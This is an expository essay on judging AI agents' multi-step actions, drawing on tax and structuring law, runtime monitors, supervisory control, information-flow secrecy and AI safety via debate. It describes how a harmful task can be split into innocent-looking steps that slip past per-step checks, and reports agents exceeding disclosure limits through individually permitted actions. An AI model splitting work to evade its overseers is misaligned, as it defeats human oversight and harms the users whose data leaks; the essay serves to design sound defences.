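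The counting argument also applies differently when someone intends harm. Nobody chooses the combination of steps that causes an accident, so the same few kinds tend to recur, and an overseer can learn them from past runs and write rules against them. Someone who intends harm can search the billion combinations for just one that the rules leave out. People or agents can also deliberately divide a harmful task so that every step looks innocent. An overseer who suspects this can't rely on how rarely harmless-looking steps have gone wrong before, because those steps came from agents and users who weren't trying to cause harm.

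## When the law treats several steps as one act

An overseer who wants to judge steps together first has to decide which ones belong together. Courts have long had the same problem, because people who face a rule about one large transaction often split it into smaller ones. Depending on the area of law, judges have looked at what people intended, whether the steps depended on each other, or the combined result.

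### Three tests from tax law

In the United States, an owner who sells a company for cash owes tax on the gain at once. An owner who exchanges it for shares in the buyer in a qualifying merger generally doesn't, because the investment continues in another form. If the owner sells those shares soon afterwards, a court has to decide whether this was a merger followed by a sale or a cash sale in two steps. The *step transaction doctrine* lets the court treat formally separate steps as one transaction if they are in substance parts of a whole.

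In the U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod, Robert A., et al. v. Comm* (1987), Judge Simpson set out the three tests that courts use. Under the *binding commitment* test, a court joins the steps if the people who took the first step were already obligated to take the later one. Under the *end result* test, it joins them if they were prearranged parts of a single transaction intended from the outset. Under the *interdependence* test, it joins them if the first step would have been fruitless without the rest of the series.

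The opinion recounts an earlier case on which two courts disagreed. In 1968 McDonald's began negotiating to buy the restaurants of a group led by Garb and Stern. The group wanted cash, but McDonald's wanted to pay in shares for accounting reasons. In March 1973 they agreed on payment in shares, which the group could include in a public sale planned for June. The merger took place on 1 April. McDonald's postponed the June sale because the market was weak, and in October the group sold virtually all its shares.

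The Tax Court found that the group had intended to sell all along but had no obligation to, and treated the merger and the sale as separate. The appeal court reversed. It asked whether the merger would have happened without the guarantee that the group could sell, and thought the answer was "certainly no". In its view, the Tax Court had claimed to apply an interdependence test but had really required a binding commitment.

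The other two tests would give different results if the group had planned to sell but liked the shares enough to merge without any guarantee. The end result test would still treat the steps as one act, because the group intended both from the start. The interdependence test would not, because the merger was worth doing without the sale.

*Penrod* concerned four relatives who merged their South Florida restaurants into McDonald's in May 1975 and sold 90% of their McDonald's shares the following January. They took almost the same steps as Garb and Stern's group, but McDonald's had proposed the deal, and Jack Penrod, who led the family, never asked for cash. In August he passed up a first chance to demand a public sale, and in October his representative told a bank that Penrod would keep about $2 million worth of the shares. However, he had set up a rival fast-food chain the day after the merger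 and needed money for it, which suggested an earlier plan to sell. The judge concluded that the family did not decide to sell until after the merger.

| Test | Garb and Stern's group | The same group, if it would have merged anyway | The Penrods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Two acts | Two acts | Two acts |
| End result | One act | One act | Two acts |
| Interdependence | One act (on appeal) | Two acts | Two acts |

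Treating several steps as one act can help the person who took them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Clark et ux* (1989), Donald Clark had given up his company in a merger for 300,000 shares in the buyer and $3.25 million in cash, after turning down an offer of 425,000 shares. The tax authority treated the cash as if his old company had paid it to him before the merger, which made much of it a dividend and added about $972,500 to his tax. The Court looked at the exchange as a whole. Clark would not have received the cash without the merger, and taking it left him with 0.92% of the buyer instead of about 1.3%. The Court therefore found the cash more like the proceeds of selling shares, which the law taxed less. Justice White dissented over how to describe the whole exchange, partly because Clark had expressly refused the all-share deal that the majority imagined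 him making first.

### Applying the tests to an agent

An overseer could apply the binding commitment test to an agent fairly easily, by checking for scheduled jobs, scripts that will run on their own, or promises the agent has sent. But an agent, like a taxpayer, can take a later step without having committed to it beforehand. Courts rarely use this test, according to The Tax Adviser, and one court warned that the doctrine would be "a dead letter" if it covered only people who were bound.

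The end result test requires knowing what was intended, and an agent that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last may never have intended the later ones. If the agent wrote a plan, the overseer can use it as evidence of intent. But the judge in *Penrod* could compare the family's testimony with letters they had sent to a bank and to McDonald's for other purposes, while an overseer may have little besides what the agent wrote for the overseer.

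The interdependence test looks more promising, because an overseer can apply much of it without knowing what the agent intends. The test is whether a step would be worth taking if the agent stopped there. In the customer-feedback case, saving raw customer records to a working file achieves nothing for the user unless a later step uses them, so the overseer has a reason to ask what that step will be. Unlike courts, developers can also rerun the agent from the same point with the email tool switched off and see whether it still collects the records. One run wouldn't prove much, since an agent's behavior varies between runs. The Tax Court noted, however, that a judge applying this test may still have to work out what result people hoped to achieve.

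Steps do not meet the test if each is useful on its own. Missouri Southern State University's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* summarises a 2010 case in which a buyer held options on three parcels of land and could exercise any of them separately, depending on how much money Congress provided. The Tax Court refused to treat the sales as one.

Suppose that on Monday an agent saves a customer list in a shared folder for the sales team. On Thursday it gives an outside designer access to the folder so that she can collect some images, which also lets her read the list. Nothing committed the agent to the second step, it didn't plan the two together, and each was useful without the other. Under all three tests, the steps are therefore separate acts. The tests are designed for people who divide a result they want into steps, but nobody here wanted the designer to have access to the list.

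### Deposits just under the limit

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A customer can avoid the report by depositing $9,500 at a time, and each deposit looks ordinary. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it an offence to split transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report, even if the money is legal. The penalty in an ordinary case is up to five years in prison.

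*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned Waldemar Ratzlaf, who lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino. When he returned with $100,000 in cash, he learned that the casino would have to report it. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank. He admitted that he did this to avoid the reports, and the lower courts thought that was enough to convict him. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that prosecutors also had to prove he knew that splitting the transactions was illegal, because the law punished only people who broke it "willfully".

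According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases after *Ratzlaf* required them to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement from September 1994, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the bank's report of a large cash transaction. The majority in *Ratzlaf* had worried about a small business owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce her risk of a tax audit. Under the amended law she commits the offence even if she has never heard of it, but a shopkeeper who makes the same deposits because that is how much cash is in the till does not.

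An overseer can often treat several steps as one without knowing their purpose. Suppose a company lets an agent make payments of up to £1,000 without asking, and the agent tries to pay one supplier £600 twice in the same day. A program can add up the payments and stop the second one. If the supplier had sent two invoices, the user can approve the payment in a few seconds. Prosecutors have to prove purpose because a mistake could send an innocent person to prison, but an overseer who only wants to ask a question needs much less evidence to link the payments. This works well for money because the company has already set a limit in units that a program can add.

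### Fifty-nine sites in the Burren

In environmental law, the effects to be added up are often harder to measure. A 1985 European directive required governments to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment before allowing them. Ireland exempted projects below a certain size, including peat extraction under 50 hectares, new forests under 70 hectares and land reclamation under 100 hectares. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Commission argued before the European Court of Justice that many small projects could together do serious damage without anyone assessing it.

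One of the Commission's examples was the Burren, a large area of limestone pavement in County Clare. A 1996 survey found 59 new reclamation sites there, covering 256 hectares, an average of just over four hectares each. Landowners had levelled the rock with bulldozers, destroying holy wells and ancient field systems. Such damage could build up without anyone planning the whole or trying to avoid the rules. Ireland objected that the Commission hadn't proved any abuse of the size limits. Ireland lost, and the environmental news site edie reported that the Court accepted that such limits ignore cumulative effects and would let developers escape assessment by splitting projects.

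Ireland's forestry rule already counted some projects together, since officials had to include any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. Applicants could easily work out whether they needed an assessment, but the Commission pointed out that several developers could plant an entire conservation area if each stayed below 70 hectares. Totals also have to be checked in time. At Clonfinane bog in County Tipperary, peat extraction began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, but it already covered more than that when somebody asked in 1996 whether it needed an assessment.

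An overseer could catch the shared folder by checking the steps' total effect. After every change, a program could list everyone who can read the customer data, and the designer would appear on the list on Thursday whether or not the agent had planned it. The overseer would still have to know beforehand to track access to customer data.

The overseer must also decide how far to follow the effects. In 2025 the US Supreme Court set a limit in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, which ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* summarises. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the dispute was whether the federal board that approved the line also had to assess the extra oil drilling it might encourage in the basin and the refining on the Gulf Coast. A lower court had said it did, but the Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to none. Kranz and Perls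 (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that an agency need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or space from the one it is reviewing, or outside its control.

The two rulings don't directly contradict each other. The Irish case was about similar work adding up in the same places, while the American one was about wells and refineries that other people might build, some of them far away. The American limit would suit overseers in one respect, because an overseer can refuse only the steps of the agents they supervise. But the effects that one reviewer doesn't have to consider still happen. As with the three agents that together slowed a company's website, someone who can see all the agents has to track their combined effect.

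### The cost of joining too much

Writing for the Court in the railway case, Justice Kavanaugh complained that reviews had become so broad that "Fewer projects make it to the finish line", as SCOTUSblog reported. The majority in *Ratzlaf* objected that people often split transactions for reasons the law accepts. In the 1860s the United States charged a two-cent duty on cheques of $20 or more, and in 1873 the Supreme Court said that someone who owed $20 could lawfully write two $10 cheques instead. At the time of *Ratzlaf*, people could give a relative $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day without having to report either as taxable. If courts treated every convenient division as a single act, people couldn't tell in advance what they were allowed to do.

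An overseer deciding which of an agent's steps to judge together would face a trade-off between predictability and flexibility. A rule that joined all steps involving the same customer within a week would be predictable, but it would flag an agent that reads a customer's email on Monday and sends her an invoice on Friday. Joining steps whenever they seemed to serve one scheme would raise fewer objections to routine work, but users couldn't know beforehand which tasks the agent would be able to finish. Judge Simpson described a similar trade-off in tax law, where the binding commitment test gives people certainty but is easy to get around, and the end result test is flexible but makes planning harder.

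Courts also have an advantage over overseers because they usually decide after all the steps have happened. The courts that considered Garb and Stern's merger ruled in 1981 and 1982, years after the sale, when they could see the whole series and still correct the tax. An overseer who realises on Thursday that Monday's step was part of something larger can usually refuse only the remaining steps. Refusing them is enough if the last step does the harm, as with the designer's access to the folder, but not if stopping halfway causes harm, as in the database migration.

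## What step-by-step checks can and cannot guarantee

Unlike most courts, an overseer has to decide while the agent is still working. Computer scientists have studied almost the same problem in programs for decades, and they have worked out the exact conditions under which approving every step guarantees that the whole plan is acceptable.

### A check with no memory

If a check's answer depends only on the action an agent proposes, and is always the same for the same action, the check accepts every sequence of actions it allows individually, in any order and with any number of repeats. It rejects any sequence that contains an action it doesn't allow.

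Suppose the rule is that an agent must not read private data and then send a message outside the company. If S contains both reading and sending, the check also accepts reading followed by sending. The overseer can prevent that only by banning reading or sending altogether. Either ban also stops agents that follow the rule, such as one that sends a message first and reads private data afterwards.

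A single bit of memory solves this. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), describes a monitor with two states that enforces a rule of this kind:

| What the monitor has stored | Agent reads a private file | Agent sends a message |
|---|---|---|
| No private file read so far | Allow, and record the reading | Allow |
| Private file read | Allow | Refuse |

This is a *history-aware check*, one that takes earlier steps into account. The monitor blocks a message if and only if sending it would complete the forbidden pair, so it allows exactly the trajectories that obey the rule.

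Other rules need more memory. To stop an agent from paying any one supplier more than £1,000 a day, the monitor has to store a running total for each supplier. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a rule like this in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, using a Qwen model that handled a calendar. The user had agreed to share only a limited amount of information, but the agent could exceed the limit through disclosures that were each permitted, and it did so in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the user's purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every breach and blocked none of the harmless runs.

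### Labels that follow the data

If a monitor stores only one bit, recording whether an agent has read a private file, it must block everything the agent tries to send afterward, even messages unrelated to the file. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor from Google that instead stores a label for every file. In the paper's example, a company lets an agent upload status reports to an outside website but wants to keep its inventory file from reaching that site. The agent uploads a report, copies the inventory into the report file, and then uploads the report again with exactly the same command. The first upload should be allowed and the second blocked, so a check that reads only the command will get at least one of them wrong.

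Tether starts with the inventory labelled "sensitive" and everything else "public". When the agent copies a file, the copy gets the same label as its source. The rule permits uploads of public files only, so Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. This works even if the agent passes the inventory through several temporary files, because each copy keeps the label. The agent can still upload other public files.

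The command that starts a script may not show what the script does, such as reading one file, writing another and contacting a website. Tether runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, records which files the command reads and writes, and holds back its network requests until the policy approves them. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, even if none did. This reduces the risk of losing track of data, but it can block harmless steps. In tests, Tether wrongly blocked 2.3% to 5.0% of harmless trajectories.

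Labels can also limit what an agent is able to do. When an agent reads a sensitive file itself, its whole working context becomes sensitive, and so does whatever it writes afterwards. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that the context's label can quickly become too restrictive. *APPA* (2026) describes agents that get stuck because their labels can only become more restrictive, and proposes ways for them to recover. Some designs have a separate model handle the sensitive text, so the planning model never sees it and its context doesn't become sensitive.

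### Bad things and good things

In 1985, Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave precise definitions of two kinds of requirement on a trajectory. A *safety property* forbids some bad thing. The bad thing can be anything, provided that every breach happens at an identifiable point and nothing the agent does later can put it right. In other words, *P* is a safety property if:

a trajectory breaks *P* ⇒ after some step *i* of it, every possible continuation breaks *P*

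"Never send a message after reading a private file" and "never pay a supplier more than £1,000 a day" are both safety properties.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as every customer who writes getting a reply. No partial trajectory can violate it, since the agent might still reply later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on single trajectories combines one safety property with one liveness property. For example, a user who asks an agent to move a backup wants it never to delete the original before a verified copy exists (safety) and to finish the move (liveness).

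Some reasonable wishes are too vague to be safety or liveness properties. A user who wants "enough" automatic tests to remain hasn't said which deletion would be one too many, the same difficulty as in the self-torturer puzzle. The rule "at least 50 tests must remain" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by counting.

Schneider (2000) studied what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a trajectory unfold and halt it. Such a monitor judges each trajectory by itself, because it never sees the others that might have happened. It can't see the future either, so it must halt a trajectory that has gone wrong even if a later step would have repaired the damage, since the agent might stop before taking that step. If it rejects a trajectory, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that any requirement such a monitor can enforce is a safety property.

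The converse, that a monitor can enforce any safety property, holds under some conditions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a gate that approves or refuses each of an agent's tool calls, and assumes that the gate's verdicts on single actions, such as whether an email contains personal details, are always right. Such a gate can enforce a requirement without ever blocking a compliant agent if and only if the requirement is a safety property and the gate's memory can distinguish acceptable beginnings of a trajectory from unacceptable ones.

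A gate can enforce a safety property by refusing exactly those steps that would turn an acceptable beginning into an unacceptable one. If the requirement isn't a safety property, some bad trajectory has only acceptable beginnings. A gate that never blocks a compliant agent must allow every step of that trajectory, and so it allows the whole trajectory.

### Duties to finish

An overseer who can only refuse steps can't make an agent do anything. Schneider describes a monitor for an online shop that, once a customer has paid, prevents the seller from doing anything except serving that customer. The seller can still do nothing and keep the money. Similarly, an overseer could refuse every step except those needed to complete a database migration, but the agent could still stop halfway.

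An overseer who can hold actions back can enforce more rules than one who can only approve or refuse them. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must follow every payment. A gate that only approves or refuses can't enforce this rule, because the agent can't take back a payment once the gate has let it through. But a monitor could keep the payment in a queue until the agent also submitted the confirmation, then release the two together. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a monitor with similar powers for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It can suppress or change an action, or insert a request for the user's confirmation. Queueing helps only if the agent can continue without the result of the queued action.

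A deadline turns a duty into a safety property, because any failure to perform the duty then occurs at a definite moment. If the deadline is a number of steps, the monitor can prevent a breach by halting the agent before it uses them up. If the deadline is an hour, halting the agent does not prevent a breach because, as Schneider points out, a monitor cannot stop time from passing.

### Refusing before the harm is in sight

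There are many things an overseer can't stop, including time, customers, colleagues and scheduled programs. In the 1980s the control theorists Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed *supervisory control*, a theory of how to supervise a system when the supervisor can prevent only some of its events.

Suppose a company must never let a contractor see its customers' emails. An agent proposes to forward everything that arrives in a project inbox to the contractor. The inbox receives only internal messages at that point, and no customer knows the address. Later the agent proposes to put the address on the company's contact page. If the overseer approves both steps, the next email a customer sends there will go to the contractor, and the overseer will have no further step to refuse.

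The overseer can find the right moment by working backwards:

1. Mark every situation in which the harm has happened.
2. Mark every situation from which an event outside the overseer's control leads to a marked one.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing more to mark.
4. Refuse any action that leads into a marked situation.

The overseer first marks "a customer's email has reached the contractor" as unsafe. It then marks "forwarding is on and the address is public", because a customer could cause the leak just by emailing that address. Either condition alone stays unmarked, because only the agent could bring about the other. So the overseer should approve whichever step the agent proposes first and refuse the other, even though nothing has leaked yet. If the starting situation is marked, even refusing every step cannot guarantee that the leak is prevented.

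Under Ramadge and Wonham's general condition, an overseer can keep a system within a set of permitted trajectories only if no event outside the overseer's control could take a permitted trajectory out of the set. They also showed that any set of acceptable trajectories contains a largest subset that meets this condition. An overseer who permits exactly that subset allows as much as possible without risking an unacceptable trajectory.

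The same method settles the database migration case. Suppose the company can't be without a database for more than an hour. If the agent switches off the old database before the new one is running, the company can exceed that limit just because time passes. That situation is therefore marked, and the overseer should refuse to let the agent switch off the old database until the new one works. The overseer doesn't need to guess whether the agent will finish the job, which was the question that divided actualists and possibilists.

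*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that works out what state a tool call would produce and checks that state before allowing the call. Because the monitor looks one step ahead, it would catch the forwarding problem only if somebody had already listed "forwarding on, address public" as unacceptable. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) describes a method closer to supervisory control. After someone rewinds or merges an agent's work, the method computes the largest safe set of trajectories, then checks each tool call against the safe continuations that remain.

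Calculations like these need a manageable list of situations, and there is no such list for an agent that can write and run any program. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a dangerous program. They imagine an agent that starts a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, starts a dangerous one. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing whether the first program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine this. If the agent has limited memory and time, prediction is possible in principle, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it and there probably isn't one.

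The result rules out a perfect predictor, but a cautious one is still possible. An overseer can assume that anything they can't exclude might happen, as Tether does when it treats a script as having passed data from one file to another. This approach means refusing some harmless steps.

How often a gate has to step in depends on how the agent reacts to a refusal. Ray gives the example of two agents that behave identically as long as nobody intervenes. After a refusal, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Records of unsupervised work would look the same for both, so a developer has to run the agent with the gate in place to measure how often the gate will step in.

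### Comparing what might have happened

Schneider's monitors check one trajectory at a time, but some requirements are about more than one. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a requirement on the whole set of trajectories a system could produce a *hyperproperty*. The most important example is secrecy. "Do not write to the network after reading a file" applies to each trajectory separately, but "What outsiders see must not depend on the secret" requires comparing trajectories, because one trajectory doesn't show what outsiders would have seen if the secret had been different.

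If a system meets a requirement on single trajectories, ruling out some of its trajectories can't make it break that requirement. This isn't true of all hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system meets the requirement that the possible outputs be independent of the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the first version couldn't do, but it reveals the secret.

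An overseer can cause an information leak by refusing steps. Suppose an agent answers clients' questions about staff absences with either "no comment" or "she's in today", and sometimes says "no comment" about people who are in. An overseer who finds this unhelpful refuses "no comment" whenever the person is in the office. Each refusal looks sensible, but from then on clients can infer from "no comment" that the person is away.

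Pandey and colleagues apply the theory to agents. In their example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share the times they are free. The assistant can also see why the user is busy at other times. In one trajectory, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers ten o'clock. In the other, the same slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers eleven. The user is free at both times in both trajectories, so neither offer is wrong. But if the assistant offered a different time because of the interview, the offer carries information the user never agreed to share.

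They write the requirement roughly as follows, for any two trajectories *t* and *t′* of the same task:

what the agent may use is the same in *t* and *t′* ⇒ what it discloses is the same in *t* and *t′*

A single trajectory is consistent with itself, so it cannot violate this requirement. A monitor that evaluates only one trajectory and never raises a false alarm must therefore approve any trajectory it is given, no matter how capable its underlying model is.

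The researchers also tested nine language models on the calendar example. When the models judged the steps of each trajectory separately, eight never objected in 30 tries. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, objected in 3 of 30, but it also objected in 1 of 30 harmless cases. When shown both trajectories side by side, Llama 4 Maverick recognised the problem in 17 of 30 tries and the other eight models recognised it every time. The failure to spot the problem in separate trajectories was almost inevitable, because neither contained anything to find on its own. For the side-by-side test, the researchers had already done the difficult part by supplying a pair that differed only in the secret. To get such a pair, an overseer of a working agent would have to rerun it with the secret changed, probably many times, since an agent may offer a different slot by chance.

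Even that comparison is easy to get wrong. In 80 tests of the same kind on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers first found what looked like a hidden signal. When they read the raw messages, they saw that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions and that their software had been counting a word that happened to differ.

An overseer who can't compare trajectories could block every message once the agent has seen anything confidential, but this would stop many harmless messages. The alternative is to limit what the agent knows. If the model that writes the message receives only a list of free slots, the message can't depend on the reasons behind the busy ones. Some designers of defences for agents accept that their systems won't fully achieve this kind of secrecy. *PACE* (2026) uses it as the standard for judging its system but describes it as "not a property we claim".

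### Proofs that do combine

The composition claim fails in general, but computer scientists have known since 1969 how to state judgments of steps so that they do combine. In that year Tony Hoare introduced a notation in which

{*P*} *a* {*Q*}

means that if *P* is true before step *a*, and *a* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards. His rule of composition is:

{*P*} *a* {*Q*} and {*Q*} *b* {*R*} together imply {*P*} *a*, then *b* {*R*}

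For example, suppose the agent that moves a company's backup makes another copy whenever a copy is corrupt, and that the verification step finishes only when a copy matches.

| Step | Must be true before | Will be true after |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the backup | The original is good | The original is good and a copy exists |
| Verify the copy | The original is good and a copy exists | The original is good and the copy matches it |
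| Delete the original | The original is good and the copy matches it | A good copy exists |

Each row begins with what the previous row ended with, so the rule applies twice, and the company still has a good backup at the end. If the agent tries to delete the original straight after copying it, the overseer refuses, because it knows only that a copy exists, and that doesn't meet the requirement for deletion.

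Checking a 30-step plan this way takes 30 judgments of single steps and 29 comparisons between neighbouring steps, instead of checks on the billion combinations counted earlier. So few checks are enough because the conditions between steps record everything about the past that matters later, as the monitor's single bit did. Barkallah and colleagues' proof checker relies on the same idea, giving each module of a proof its own premises and conclusion.

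A verdict of this kind requires more than finding a step acceptable, because the overseer has to state what each step needs and what it leaves behind. The final guarantee covers only those stated conditions. If the agent had copied the backup to a folder that anyone on the internet can open, every entry in the table would still be true. To prevent that, the overseer would have to add "only staff can read any copy" to each condition. The rule also doesn't cover an agent that stops in the middle of a step, since Hoare's notation applies only to steps that finish.

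### Two agents at once

Hoare's rule assumes that nothing else changes between one step and the next. Suppose a second agent is deleting duplicate files from the company's storage. Its reasoning is sound, because deleting one of two identical files leaves the other. The first agent copies the backup and verifies the copy. The second agent then finds two identical files and deletes the copy. The first agent, having already verified the copy, deletes the original, and no backup is left.

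In 1976 Susan Owicki and David Gries described when separate proofs about programs that run in parallel can be combined. Each program needs its own proof, and no step of either program may make false a condition the other's proof relies on. They called the second requirement *freedom from interference*. The tidying agent's deletion violates it by making "the copy matches the original" false while the first agent still relies on that condition.

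The test takes more work than Hoare's rule. If two agents each take 30 steps, each proof contains 31 conditions, including those at the beginning and end. Someone has to check each agent's 30 steps against the other's 31 conditions, which makes 1,860 checks. Two overseers who each supervise one agent make none of these checks. The usual solution is a lock, which here would prevent anyone else from deleting either file until the first agent has finished.

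### Secure parts, insecure whole

Secrecy requirements are harder to combine. In 1988, Daryl McCullough showed that two components can each keep a secret separately but reveal it when connected. Pandey and colleagues present their work on agents as a modern form of this finding.

In an example similar to his, two mail desks handle secret messages. At the end of the day, each desk publicly announces whether the total number of messages it received and sent was odd or even. Each desk also tosses a coin during the day to decide whether to send one extra message. The coin toss makes either announcement equally likely whatever messages came in, so a desk on its own reveals nothing about them.

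Now suppose the desks are connected so that everything one sends goes to the other, and only desk A receives messages from outside. Both desks count every message that passes between them, but A also counts the messages from outside, so its total is higher by exactly that number. If the desks exchange four messages and one arrives from outside, A announces "odd" and B announces "even". Anyone who hears two different announcements knows that an odd number of secret messages came in. The coin tosses no longer hide this, because they affect both totals equally.

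Computer scientists have since found stronger kinds of secrecy that survive some ways of connecting components, but there is no simple general recipe. *Verification of Hyperproperties* (2015), a CPS-VO page about a research project in this area, still described building secure systems from components with known security properties as an important and unsolved problem.

Agents can also fail together in simpler ways. One agent may be able to read customer records but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read the records. Together, they can leak the records. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a general version, in which some capability becomes available only to whoever holds several others at once. Spera acknowledges that the pattern is well known in logic and computer security. The paper claims that designing the separate agents better can't solve the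 problem, which is true if nobody reviews them together. But if the company has written down which capabilities combine into a forbidden one, a program can quickly check any particular group of agents. Listing in advance every dangerous group that contains no smaller dangerous group is much harder.

### The conditions, and how often they hold

Approving steps one at a time secures the whole trajectory against a given harm if all of the following are true:

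1. Somebody has stated the requirement, and every breach of it would happen at an identifiable point in a single trajectory.
2. The check stores enough about the earlier steps to recognise that point.
3. The overseer sees every relevant effect of a step before it happens, and judges it correctly.
4. The overseer refuses any step after which events outside their control could complete the harm.
5. No other agent undoes anything that an approval relied on.

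If all five conditions hold, no breach can occur. Any breach would have to happen at some particular point. If the agent's own step caused it, the overseer would have recognised and refused that step, and the last two conditions rule out any other cause.

Nobody seems to have directly counted how many real tasks meet these conditions, but some evidence bears on individual conditions. The first condition often fails because nobody has stated the requirement. In Li and colleagues' office tests, which used tasks that agents tend to fail, unwritten restrictions accounted for about as many failures as written ones that the agent had found. A step-by-step check could enforce only the written restrictions as they stand.

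For the second condition, Spera's paper gives a rough idea of how often steps depend on several earlier ones. In 900 trajectories from two public benchmarks for tool-using agents, 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one earlier result, as a travel itinerary needs both a flight and a hotel booking. These are ordinary dependencies, so the figure doesn't measure how often steps combine to cause harm. It does suggest that a check of only the current action would often lack relevant information. Spera works for a company that has a provisional patent on the method.

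Existing tools differ widely in how much of the history they use. Pandey and colleagues judged six published mechanisms from their designs, without running them, on eight kinds of breach that can't be detected from the current action alone. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none of the eight. The two strongest systems covered seven, and no system covered dependence on secrets that shows up only when trajectories are compared. These counts don't reflect how often each kind of breach occurs, and some may be far more common than others.

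The third and fourth conditions are easiest to meet for agents that write code in an isolated copy of a project, since the overseer can inspect what a command did and throw the result away. Tether depends on this. It can't trace data through some systems, such as a running database, and can only block access to them. It also can't stop harm that breaks none of its data-flow rules, such as a badly judged edit to a file the agent was allowed to change.

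## Debate over the plan as a whole

A monitor can enforce only stated requirements, and nobody has thought to forbid many of the harmful combinations of steps. Someone has to look for these combinations in the particular plan. The agent that wrote the plan may be best placed to find them, but if its developers reward it for finishing tasks, it has little reason to report them. In debate, a second AI system looks for them and wins by finding them.

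### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person who knows less than they do decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

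In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to consider the passport. The debate has skipped most of what anyone could say about the two places, because each side chose the point it thought the other couldn't answer. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, since Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

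Debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as a hypothesis to test. They tried it on a toy problem in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six dots of the image. Alone, the program was right 59.4% of the time. When one debater argued for the true digit and another for a false one, taking turns to choose which dots to reveal, it was right 88.9% of the time. This result depended on the lying debater announcing its false digit in advance. The liar did much better when it could change its claim to fit the dots already revealed.

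A written plan could serve as the same kind of commitment. If the agent can promise a new precaution every time someone objects, the judge never rules on a fixed plan.

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly for training. People judge debates while the system is learning, and afterwards it answers without one. An overseer could also hold a debate before approving a real plan, which is the most relevant use here. But for an agent that acts in the world, Irving and colleagues suggested "one debate per action", because the agent can't work out an action until it has taken the one before. However well the debaters argue, this produces a separate verdict on each action rather than a verdict on the whole plan. They also describe debates over answers too long for the judge to read, such as a 100-page report, in which the debaters reveal only the parts in dispute. That format would suit a long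 written plan better than one debate per action.

### Narrowing the dispute

In the recursive form of debate, the debaters keep dividing the disputed claim until they reach a piece small enough for the judge to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work for a large change to a computer program. One system writes the change and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The coder defends the function by tracing it line by line. The reviewer picks the line that calls a software library and claims that the library doesn't do what the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is running.

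Narrowing is safe if the truth of the large claim depends on the small ones in a way the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong. Bob says which, Alice divides that half in two, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example of a huge task that a judge can supervise by checking a few sums and one number.

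The composition claim holds for counting, because the counts of the two halves add up to the count of the whole, but it doesn't hold for plans. Suppose an agent argues that its plan is acceptable because each of its 30 steps is, and the critic has to choose one step to dispute. If the harm comes from a combination of steps, the judge finds nothing wrong with the chosen step and approves the plan. The critic's real objection is that acceptable steps don't guarantee an acceptable plan, but the rules don't let it dispute that inference. Irving and colleagues raise a similar worry, writing that narrowing to one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general.

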